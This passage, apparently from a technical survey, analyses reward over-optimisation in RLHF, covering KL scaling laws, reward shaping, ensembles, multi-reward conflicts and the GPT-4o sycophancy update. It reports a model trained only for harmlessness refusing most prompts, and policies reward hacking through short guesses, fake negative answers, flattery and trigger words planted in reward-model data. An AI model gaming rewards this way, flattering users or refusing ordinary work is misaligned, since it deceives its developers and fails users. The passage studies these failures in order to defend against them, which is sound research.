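The $\ln M$ comes from picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. The comparisons cover a limited number of responses, so they can only help to find the best of that many. The formula implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

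To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-$n$ selection and an idealised form of KL-regularised training, but not PPO. Gao and colleagues report that PPO uses far more KL for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 units doesn't help in setting a KL target for PPO.

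Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge which of two stories was better. They used online DPO, which learns directly from these pairwise verdicts and has no critic. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, at about step 320 for the 4-billion one, and near the end of the 460 steps for the two smaller ones. In contrast, the two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared under PPO peaked at almost the same KL. The two studies used different optimisers, tasks and judges, so it is uncertain whether larger policies generally over-optimise sooner.

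A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2 per cent of a fixed set of story pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3 per cent after 300, but the gold model gave a higher rating to the policy trained with the 250-step version. The gold model may have ranked such policies wrongly, however. In two settings where it clearly favoured one policy over another, a different judge agreed in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

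### Limiting the time spent on the preference reward

The simplest response to the law is to train on the preference reward for less time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps with GRPO and used preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward. For mathematics, programming and logic, it used rule-based rewards throughout.

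The evidence comes from one run with the reward model for helpfulness, in which the reward trended upwards while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest, fell. This happened even though DeepSeek had tried to prevent length bias by giving the preferred and rejected responses in the comparison data similar lengths.

The curves support limiting this kind of training, but not to 400 steps specifically, because *DeepSeek-R1* does not compare final models with shorter and longer preference phases. Codeforces also measures programming skill, not whether people like the responses, so the policy could have become worse at programming while its ordinary answers were still improving.

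### Bounding the reward

Another remedy is to make very high scores worth little extra. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference-model response to the same prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR), because the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference response. In their experiments, this estimate matched a separate judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that.

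The reward rises quickly at first and then levels off. This also changes its balance with the KL penalty. The last column shows which $\beta$ would give the same balance with the unshaped score if PAR uses the paper's setting of 0.005:

| Score above the reference | PAR reward | Increase per extra point of score | Equivalent $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
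| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |

PAR therefore acts like a KL penalty that grows stronger as the score rises. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one epoch and compared its responses with those of the starting model. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3, another language model, preferred the trained model's response, after a correction for length. A model no better than the starting one would win 50 per cent of the comparisons.

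| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1 |
| Standardised with running mean and spread | 0.03 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 |
| From a reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Standardising the scores had steadied the Icelandic summarisation runs, but it did not help here. In a second epoch, win rates fell for weight averaging and min–max rescaling but stayed high for PAR.

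The table exaggerates what PAR adds to a carefully monitored run, because it compares final checkpoints. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. Part of the benefit may come from the stronger effective KL penalty. With the unshaped score, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the preference reward and improved the win rate, but the table does not include a run with a retuned $\beta$.

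Fu and colleagues' experiments on other models show that over-optimisation can end in a falling preference reward. With the unshaped score, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model exploited the reward model between about steps 1,500 and 2,500. Soon afterwards, the preference reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed a similar pattern, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not. They suspect that very large rewards make the critic unstable.

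The results with GRPO, which has no critic, support this explanation. GRPO runs with the unshaped score did not collapse, and PAR made less difference. On the Llama model, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On the Qwen model, the unshaped score did slightly better than PAR, 0.84 against 0.81. Bounding the reward seems most useful in PPO, where it protects the critic and also limits the incentive to exploit the reward model.

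### Ensembles and shared errors

If several reward models make different mistakes, a developer can combine their scores to reduce the effect of any one model's mistake. Suppose three models give a poor response scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0. Averaging the scores gives a reward of 0.9, while taking the minimum gives −1.0. The minimum is more cautious because it is high only when all the models score the response highly.

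The minimum of several reward models' scores is meaningful only if the scores share a zero point, which the usual training loss does not ensure. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training to keep the scores for each pair of responses centred near zero. Even then, the minimum generally did worse than the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation under PPO and always matched or beat a single reward model in final gold reward. Eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. To save computation, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* used one network with three output layers, each producing its own score. PPO reached a similar gold reward with this network as with three separate reward models.

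No way of combining scores can correct an error that all the models share. In the example above, if all three scores were 2.0, the poor response would receive 2.0 under every rule. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement between judges reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors common to all. Each additional similar judge also helps less. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.5.

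Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble can share errors. Ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single models. But even with ensembles, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. A network with several output layers probably has more shared errors than separate models do, because its scores all depend on the same internal features.

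### Fresh comparisons during training

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues extended their law to this case. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted gain rises by $b\,d \ln k$. In the earlier example at $d = 2.72$, the predicted gain is 1.36 with one round, 2.30 with two, 2.85 with three and 3.24 with four. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$.

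In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a gold reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth. For most methods, gains diminished after three rounds. These results are consistent with the formula's diminishing returns, though the researchers did not test its exact numbers.

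Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave much better results than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was safe but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. New comparisons can correct the reward model but still leave the policy with behaviour it has already learned.

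### Preferences that flip under rewording

A reward model can also make errors on text very close to its training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases in which a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, but reverses the order after changes that leave the better response better. The researchers tried three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response to which the score was most sensitive, and repeated this until the order flipped.
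- **Added phrases.** The researchers appended a warning to the better response and a statement that the answer was helpful and safe to the worse one. In one example, this was enough to make a wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence score higher than the right one.
- **Hidden triggers.** After someone had tampered with the reward model's training data, a single meaningless word in the prompt reversed the order.

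The researchers searched for changes that would cause a flip, so their examples do not show how often ordinary rewording causes one. But PPO reinforces whatever wording raises the score. If a sentence about being safe and helpful earns extra reward, the policy can learn to add it to every answer. A developer can check for this before training by rewording a few hundred responses, adding such sentences to some of them, and measuring how much the scores change.

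The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts, to trace the flips to particular features inside the reward model. Suppressing those features, or training a small correction on top of them, substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining the reward model. A repaired reward model still needs a test in a training run, because the results of Raychev and colleagues suggest that better accuracy on fixed pairs does not guarantee a better policy.

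### Stopping on an independent judge

Whatever remedy developers use, they need a measure other than the reward model's score to decide when to stop training. Blind comparisons by people are the best measure. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but it should come from a different model family than the reward model and be trained on different preference data, so that it is less likely to share the reward model's errors.

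Fu and colleagues checked their automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, against two of the paper's authors on 200 comparisons from PPO runs with PAR. The judge gave the trained policies a win rate of 68.5 per cent, and the two people gave 70.0 and 71.5. On individual comparisons, the judge agreed with each person about 75 per cent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 78 per cent of the time. The judge's average win rates were therefore reasonable for these runs, but the check did not cover the unshaped runs, where odd responses were more common.

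The test set in that paper has 256 prompts, so a win rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A drop of 3 points at one checkpoint is therefore a poor reason to stop training, but a decline over several checkpoints while the preference reward keeps rising is strong evidence of over-optimisation. The developer can then return to a checkpoint from before the decline and confirm the choice on new prompts.

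## Why one reward falls while the weighted sum rises

A preference reward can fall even if the reward model is accurate, the critic makes no errors and every update is small. PPO optimizes the weighted sum, and the change that raises the sum fastest may lower one of its terms. Whether this happens depends on the weights and on how the rewards vary together across the policy's responses.

### The effect of a single step

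Suppose the total has two terms, a preference reward with weight $w_p$ and a task reward with weight $w_t$. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the average preference reward, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises it fastest, and let $g_t$ be the same for the task reward. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the total is $w_p g_p + w_t g_t$. A small step of size $\alpha$ in that direction changes the average preference reward by about

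$$\alpha\, g_p \cdot (w_p g_p + w_t g_t) = \alpha\big(w_p |g_p|^2 + w_t\, (g_p \cdot g_t)\big)$$

The first term in the bracket is never negative. The second is negative when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, and the preference reward falls when it outweighs the first. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, this happens when

$$\cos \varphi < -\frac{w_p |g_p|}{w_t |g_t|}$$

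A cosine cannot be below −1, so the preference reward can fall only if the weighted task gradient is the longer of the two gradients. If it is ten times as long, a cosine just below −0.1 is enough, so the gradients can be almost at right angles.

For example, if $g_p = (1, 0)$, $g_t = (-1, 2)$, $w_p = 1$ and $w_t = 2$, the gradient of the total is $(-1, 4)$. A step of size 0.01 lowers the preference reward by 0.01, raises the task reward by 0.09 and raises the total by 0.17. The preference reward would rise only if $w_p$ were above 2.

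The weighted sum changes by $\alpha$ times the squared length of its gradient, so a small enough step cannot lower it. If the sum rises and the weights are positive, at least one reward must rise too. Conflict between the rewards therefore does not sufficiently explain why all of them would fall at once. The KL penalty, the critic or the step size is a more likely cause.

Real updates follow this formula only approximately. The code estimates the gradients from a batch, clipping removes some tokens from the update, and Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Methods that balance the gradients during training still start from this formula. For example, *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes how a gradient for user interest can interfere with one for accuracy and completeness, and restricts the update to directions that disturb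 accuracy and completeness as little as possible.

### The same condition in terms of scores

Computing a separate gradient for every reward is expensive. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a similar condition that needs only the scores. Their step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\alpha S}$, where $S$ is its weighted total, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small $\alpha$, the average preference reward changes by about

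$$\alpha\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_p, S) = \alpha\big(w_p \mathrm{Var}(r_p) + w_t\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_p, r_t)\big)$$

The covariance of two rewards is positive if responses that score well on one tend to score well on the other, and negative if they tend to score badly on the other. A reward's variance corresponds to the squared length of its gradient, and the covariance of two rewards corresponds to the dot product of their gradients.

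The formula uses the covariance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Pooling the responses from all prompts first can give the wrong sign. Easy questions may score high on both rewards and hard questions low on both, which makes the pooled covariance positive even if people prefer the wrong answers to any given question over the correct ones. A PPO run that samples one response per prompt needs extra samples to estimate the covariance within each prompt. The estimate also needs to be repeated during training, because the sign can change as the policy's responses change.

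### When training reaches the optimum

With one reward, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. With several, it uses the weighted sum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x, y)\Big)$$

Raising $w_k$ slightly changes the logarithm of each response's probability at a rate of $(r_k - \bar r_k)/\beta$, where $\bar r_k$ is the policy's current average for that reward. Responses with an above-average $r_k$ therefore become more likely. Multiplying by another reward $r_j$ and averaging gives

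$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_j]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is again within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use this result to analyse Lagrangian methods, which choose weights to satisfy constraints.

In one example, a prompt has three responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Response A is correct but unpopular, B is wrong but popular, and C is wrong and moderately popular. The weights are $w_t = 2$ and $w_p = 1$, and $\beta = 1$.

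| Response | Task reward | Preference reward | Weighted total | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The values in the last column are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, each divided by their sum, 11.76. The average preference reward falls from 0.50 to $0.23 + 0.5 \times 0.14$, or about 0.30. The average task reward rises from 0.33 to 0.63, so the weighted total rises from 1.17 to 1.56. Subtracting the KL divergence of 0.19 leaves a penalised total of 1.37. No other policy has a higher penalised total with these weights, so better optimisation would not restore the preference reward.

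Keeping $w_t = 2$ and changing only $w_p$ gives:

| $w_p$ | Task reward | Preference reward | Weighted total before | Weighted total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 2.17 | 2.56 |

A preference weight of 1 limits the fall in the preference reward, which would drop to 0.16 without it. Keeping the preference reward at its starting value of 0.50 takes a weight of 2, and the task reward then reaches only 0.42. With a weight of 3, the task reward ends below its starting value. The weighted total rises in every row.

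When $j$ and $k$ are the same reward, the covariance in the formula is a variance, which cannot be negative. Raising a reward's weight therefore never lowers its average at the optimum. If a developer raises the preference weight and the preference reward ends lower, the run probably did not get close to the optimum, possibly because of a poor critic or overly large updates.

The conflict in the example also depends on the available responses. Suppose the reference model had a fourth equally likely response, D, that was correct and popular, with a score of 1 on each reward. With the original weights, training would raise the preference reward from 0.63 to 0.74 and the task reward from 0.50 to 0.86. A falling preference reward may therefore mean that the policy rarely samples responses that score well on both rewards, even though such responses exist.

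### Conflicts in real training runs

The conflict is most extreme when a model is trained on one reward and measured on another. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained with PPO only to be harmless refused most prompts. It scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness.

Rewards can also conflict severely when they are weighted equally. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on mathematics with the sum of three rewards, for accuracy, format and length, each between 0 and 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Under this sum, a short, well-formatted wrong answer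 scores 2, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted scores 1.

In the main comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved an average of 55.9 per cent of problems across three test sets before training. After training on the equal sum, it solved 37.5 per cent with GRPO and 54.3 per cent with PPO. PPO also learned less from the easy rewards, raising compliance with the format from 25.6 to 53.5 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 94.4 per cent. PPO's smaller drop in accuracy may partly reflect slower learning, so it is weak evidence that PPO is safer. The equal sum does not always lower accuracy. With GRPO, it raised the accuracy of a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent.

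Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with REINFORCE on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together, and on accuracy alone as a control for the effect of combining rewards, with three random seeds each. Accuracy ended at 0.359 with all three rewards and 0.535 with accuracy alone. It fell by 0.141 from its peak in the combined runs and by 0.059 in the accuracy-only runs, so ordinary instability explains less than half of the fall in the combined runs. Responses at the end of training averaged 113 tokens in the combined runs and 505 in the accuracy-only runs.

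The one-step formulas do not fully explain this result. The cosines between the rewards' gradients were mostly at or above zero throughout training, and accuracy covaried negatively with the total on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts. Lu and Jiang point out that their formula describes only one small step. Real steps are larger, and an update for one prompt also changes the responses to others. The absence of negative cosines therefore does not show that the rewards are compatible, and a run on the important reward alone is a more reliable test.

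The covariance was more informative in an instruction-following task. One reward, a rough stand-in for helpfulness, increased with response length up to 150 words. It had a negative covariance with the total on 42 per cent of prompts and fell by 0.04, while the reward for following instructions rose by 0.19. The fall had a standard deviation of 0.03, so it only weakly supports the formula.

The conciseness reward in these experiments was unusually harsh because it rewarded responses shorter than the average of all earlier training responses, and that average fell as the policy learned to write less. On a programming task, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The results also depended on the starting model, since a Qwen3 base model of similar size did not lose accuracy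 on mathematics when trained on the same weighted sum with GRPO.

### Why the easier reward can win

A fixed length limit can do similar damage. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses why, using a simple model with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward is for what the developer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for something desirable but easier, such as a short answer.

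For a given prompt, the policy produces a shortcut, a serious attempt or a useless response that earns nothing. Let $c$ be the chance of earning both rewards, which is the same for a shortcut and a serious attempt. Let $q$ be the chance that a serious attempt succeeds in the remaining cases.

| Choice | Both rewards | Only auxiliary | Only primary | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | $c$ | $1-c$ | 0 | 0 |
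| Serious attempt | $c$ | 0 | $(1-c)q$ | $(1-c)(1-q)$ |
| Useless response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With $c = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, a serious attempt is correct 91 per cent of the time and a shortcut 10 per cent. But the shortcut averages 1.10 points under the plain sum and the attempt 1.01, because the attempt sometimes scores nothing. The difference is $(1-c)(1-q) = 0.09$, so the shortcut scores higher on average whenever $c$ and $q$ are both below 1, even if an attempt almost always succeeds.

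Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then moves all the probability to the shortcut, whatever the policy's initial preferences. The theorem covers any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives a response with only one of the two rewards the same total whichever reward it is. Earning one reward must also give a higher total than earning none, and earning the second must not lower the total.

In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45 per cent chance of a serious attempt and a 5 per cent chance of a shortcut. The serious attempt first becomes more likely, because it scores higher than the useless response, but the shortcut later replaces it. If the developer wants 90 per cent correctness and 10 per cent brevity, the quality of the policy rises early in training and then falls to 0.19, whereas a policy that always made a serious attempt would score 0.83. A run can therefore improve for a long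 time before the primary reward begins to fall.

The proof assumes a single prompt, three possible actions, and updates equal to their expected value, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty. It describes where training ends, which can take a long time to reach. In one calculation with $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the probability of the shortcut took a million updates to reach 99 per cent. Language models also share parameters across prompts and can discover new kinds of response, so the theorem explains a tendency but cannot be used to predict when a particular run will fail.

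The theorem is about GRPO, but Li and colleagues show that the same argument holds for the exact policy gradient, the update that PPO approximates when its critic is accurate and its steps are small. Using this gradient also gives a simple rule for unequal weights. The two choices earn the same when they earn both rewards. In the remaining cases the shortcut earns the auxiliary weight $w_a$, and the attempt earns $q$ times the primary weight $w_1$. The shortcut loses only if

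$$\frac{w_a}{w_1} < q$$

If 30 per cent of attempts succeed, the auxiliary weight must be less than 0.3 times the primary weight. A weight that is safe on easy questions can therefore be too high on hard ones.

GRPO adds a further problem because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard question is correct and one is short. If an auxiliary reward for short responses has a weight of 0.1, the short response earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. GRPO then gives the short response an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantage, so lowering the weight has no effect on such a group. PPO code that rescales advantages over a whole batch should suffer less from this, because correct responses to other prompts raise the standard deviation and so keep the auxiliary reward's effect small.

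### The runs on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues tested the prediction with GRPO on two Qwen3 models, using 500 training steps and no KL penalty in the main runs. In mathematics, the auxiliary reward went either to responses under 200 tokens or to negative final answers. Rewarding negative answers imitated a flaw in a grader, since only about 5 per cent of the problems had a negative answer. In programming, the auxiliary reward went either to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or to programs that ended within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

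The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts. The equal sum adds the two rewards with the same weight. The last column uses the gated reward that Li and colleagues propose.

| Auxiliary reward | Model size | Before training | Correctness only | Equal sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | 1.7 billion | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
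| Short response | 4 billion | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 1.7 billion | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | 4 billion | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| Fast program | 1.7 billion | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Fast program | 4 billion | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Immediate exit | 1.7 billion | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Immediate exit | 4 billion | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

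The equal sum did worse than correctness alone in every row. With the brevity reward, both models ended up writing only a final answer of about nine tokens, usually a guess. The larger model got 20.7 per cent of single attempts right and solved 22.0 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts, so the extra attempts hardly helped. With the reward for negative answers, almost every final answer was negative.

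In the brevity run, the larger model still finished above its starting score of 0.076. That score was probably low because responses were limited to 512 tokens. Before training, they averaged 497 tokens, so many must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. The loss is therefore clearest in comparison with training on correctness alone.

The effect also appeared outside the small Qwen models. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on the sum of the rewards for correctness and negative answers, its accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most of training, then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. With the brevity reward, its accuracy oscillated and ended at 0.579. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reason within a 128-token limit and kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone.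 When a model can learn short but real solutions, the easier reward may reduce accuracy somewhat without causing a collapse.

### Lower weights and a KL penalty

Reducing the weight of the reward for negative answers delayed the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for this reward on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Every run ended with almost entirely negative answers and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 when only correctness was rewarded. A low weight did not prevent the loss with the brevity reward either. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, pass@4 was 0.202 for the smaller model and 0.213 for the larger one.

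The same weights prevented it in one setting. With the reward for negative answers, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and gave negative answers only 4.1 per cent of the time. The experiments don't isolate why the weights worked for this larger model. It may have found at least one correct answer in a group more often, which keeps the small auxiliary weight effective. Since the 30-billion-parameter run collapsed late, longer training might also have changed the result.

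Li and colleagues added a KL penalty to the equal sum at two strengths, and neither solved the problem. With a coefficient of 0.01, the shortcut still took over, and with a coefficient of 1, accuracy stayed close to its level before training. They tested no values in between, so the results do not rule out a useful intermediate setting. A Lagrangian method that adjusted the auxiliary weight automatically also failed in these tests.

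### Paying the second reward only when the first is earned

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, replaces the sum with a product. If $r_1$ is the primary reward and $r_2$ the auxiliary one, the total is

$$R = r_1 \cdot \frac{1 + b\, r_2}{1 + b}$$

where $b$ sets the size of the bonus. With $b = 1$, as in the main experiments, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. The shortcut then earns only $c$ on average, while a serious attempt earns $c + 0.5(1-c)q$. In the simple model, GRPO always ends up choosing the attempt, provided that $b$ and $q$ are above 0 and $c$ is below 1. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, can also make one reward conditional on another.

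On the 4-billion-parameter model with the brevity reward, gating reached a pass@4 of 0.581, slightly below the 0.634 for correctness alone and well above the 0.220 for the equal sum. Its responses averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 for correctness alone, and 33.2 per cent of them were both correct and short, the highest share of any method. The size of the bonus, $b$, made little difference on the smaller model, where values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 0.254 and 0.282.

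Rewarding correct long answers is an important part of the method. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that gave credit only when a response earned both rewards. With the brevity reward, this rule reached just 0.219 on the larger model. Early in training, a policy that hasn't yet learned to solve problems concisely gets almost no credit for long correct solutions under this rule, so it can end up learning mostly from short guesses that happen to be right.

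The method also includes a way to choose the primary reward. The developer trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 GRPO steps, then chooses the reward whose copy has the smallest KL divergence per token from the starting model, measured on the copy's own responses. The idea is that an easily exploited reward pushes the policy towards responses that the starting model would almost never write. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 4.18 per token for the copy trained for brevity and 1.01 for the copy trained for correctness. Under this rule, correctness was the primary reward in all eight combinations of model and auxiliary reward.

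When Li and colleagues measured the divergence on the starting model's responses instead, the order reversed, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. The starting model almost never writes a nine-token answer, so its responses give little information about how likely the trained copy is to write one.

The reward that causes the least drift is not necessarily the one that matters most to the developer. A reward for polite wording might cause little drift because the starting model is already polite, and the procedure would then select politeness over correctness. A developer who knows which reward should come first can name it and skip the test runs. The method also assumes that one reward should come first, which may not be true for an assistant that has to be both helpful and harmless.

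A learned preference score has an arbitrary zero point, so using it as $r_2$ can rank a correct answer below a wrong one. With $b = 1$, for example, a correct answer with a preference score of −1.5 would get a total of −0.25, while a wrong answer gets 0. Passing the score through the logistic function first would prevent this by keeping it between 0 and 1. Gating also removes the preference signal from every wrong answer, so the policy learns nothing about style on questions it never solves. Li and colleagues tested only auxiliary rewards that a program can check, and only with GRPO, so the benefit of gating for PPO with a reward model remains a reasonable guess.

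### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had a problem of this kind in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

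OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the combination may have caused the problem.

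The covariance formula shows how such a combination could work. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to the share of responses that agree with a user's false belief. If that share is $p$ before training, a small amount of optimisation changes it by about

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average reward of the responses that agree minus the average reward of those that correct the user. With several rewards, $\Delta$ is the weighted sum of their separate differences.

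Suppose a reward for accuracy is 0.4 lower on average for agreeing responses, and a reward from user ratings is 0.6 higher. With weights of 1 and 0.5, $\Delta$ is $-0.4 + 0.3 = -0.1$, and agreement becomes less common. Halving the weight on accuracy changes $\Delta$ to $-0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1$, and agreement becomes more common, although neither reward has changed. The formula implies that the shift is small when the starting model almost always corrects the user, because $p$ is then close to 0. Shapira and colleagues show that the averages can mislead under stronger optimisation, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards may determine the result.

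OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. The user trials were a poor independent check on the new reward because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the reward used. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after completing the release and began a full rollback to the earlier version the next day.

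OpenAI does not say what the primary reward measured, how much weight each reward had, or which optimiser it used. It published no reward curves, so outsiders cannot tell whether the primary reward fell or just rose more slowly than it otherwise would have. It also does not report a training run with only the user-feedback reward removed, which would show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

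## Reward scale and separate normalisation

OpenAI did not publish the weights of the rewards behind the GPT-4o update, and the weights alone would not have shown how much each reward shaped it. A reward's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary between responses. If a reward gives every response the same score, its weight has no effect, because adding the same amount to every total favours none of them.

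### The effective weight

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards both have a weight of 1, and their standard deviations among responses to the same prompt are 1.2 and 0.1. Scoring one standard deviation above average on the first reward adds 1.2 to a response's total, but doing so on the second adds only 0.1. The first reward therefore has 12 times the influence, despite the equal weights. A reward's effective weight is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, $w_k \sigma_k$.

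*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio for GRPO. When the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's effective weight divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 1.204, so the correlations are 0.997 for the first reward and 0.083 for the second, and the updates barely depend on the second.

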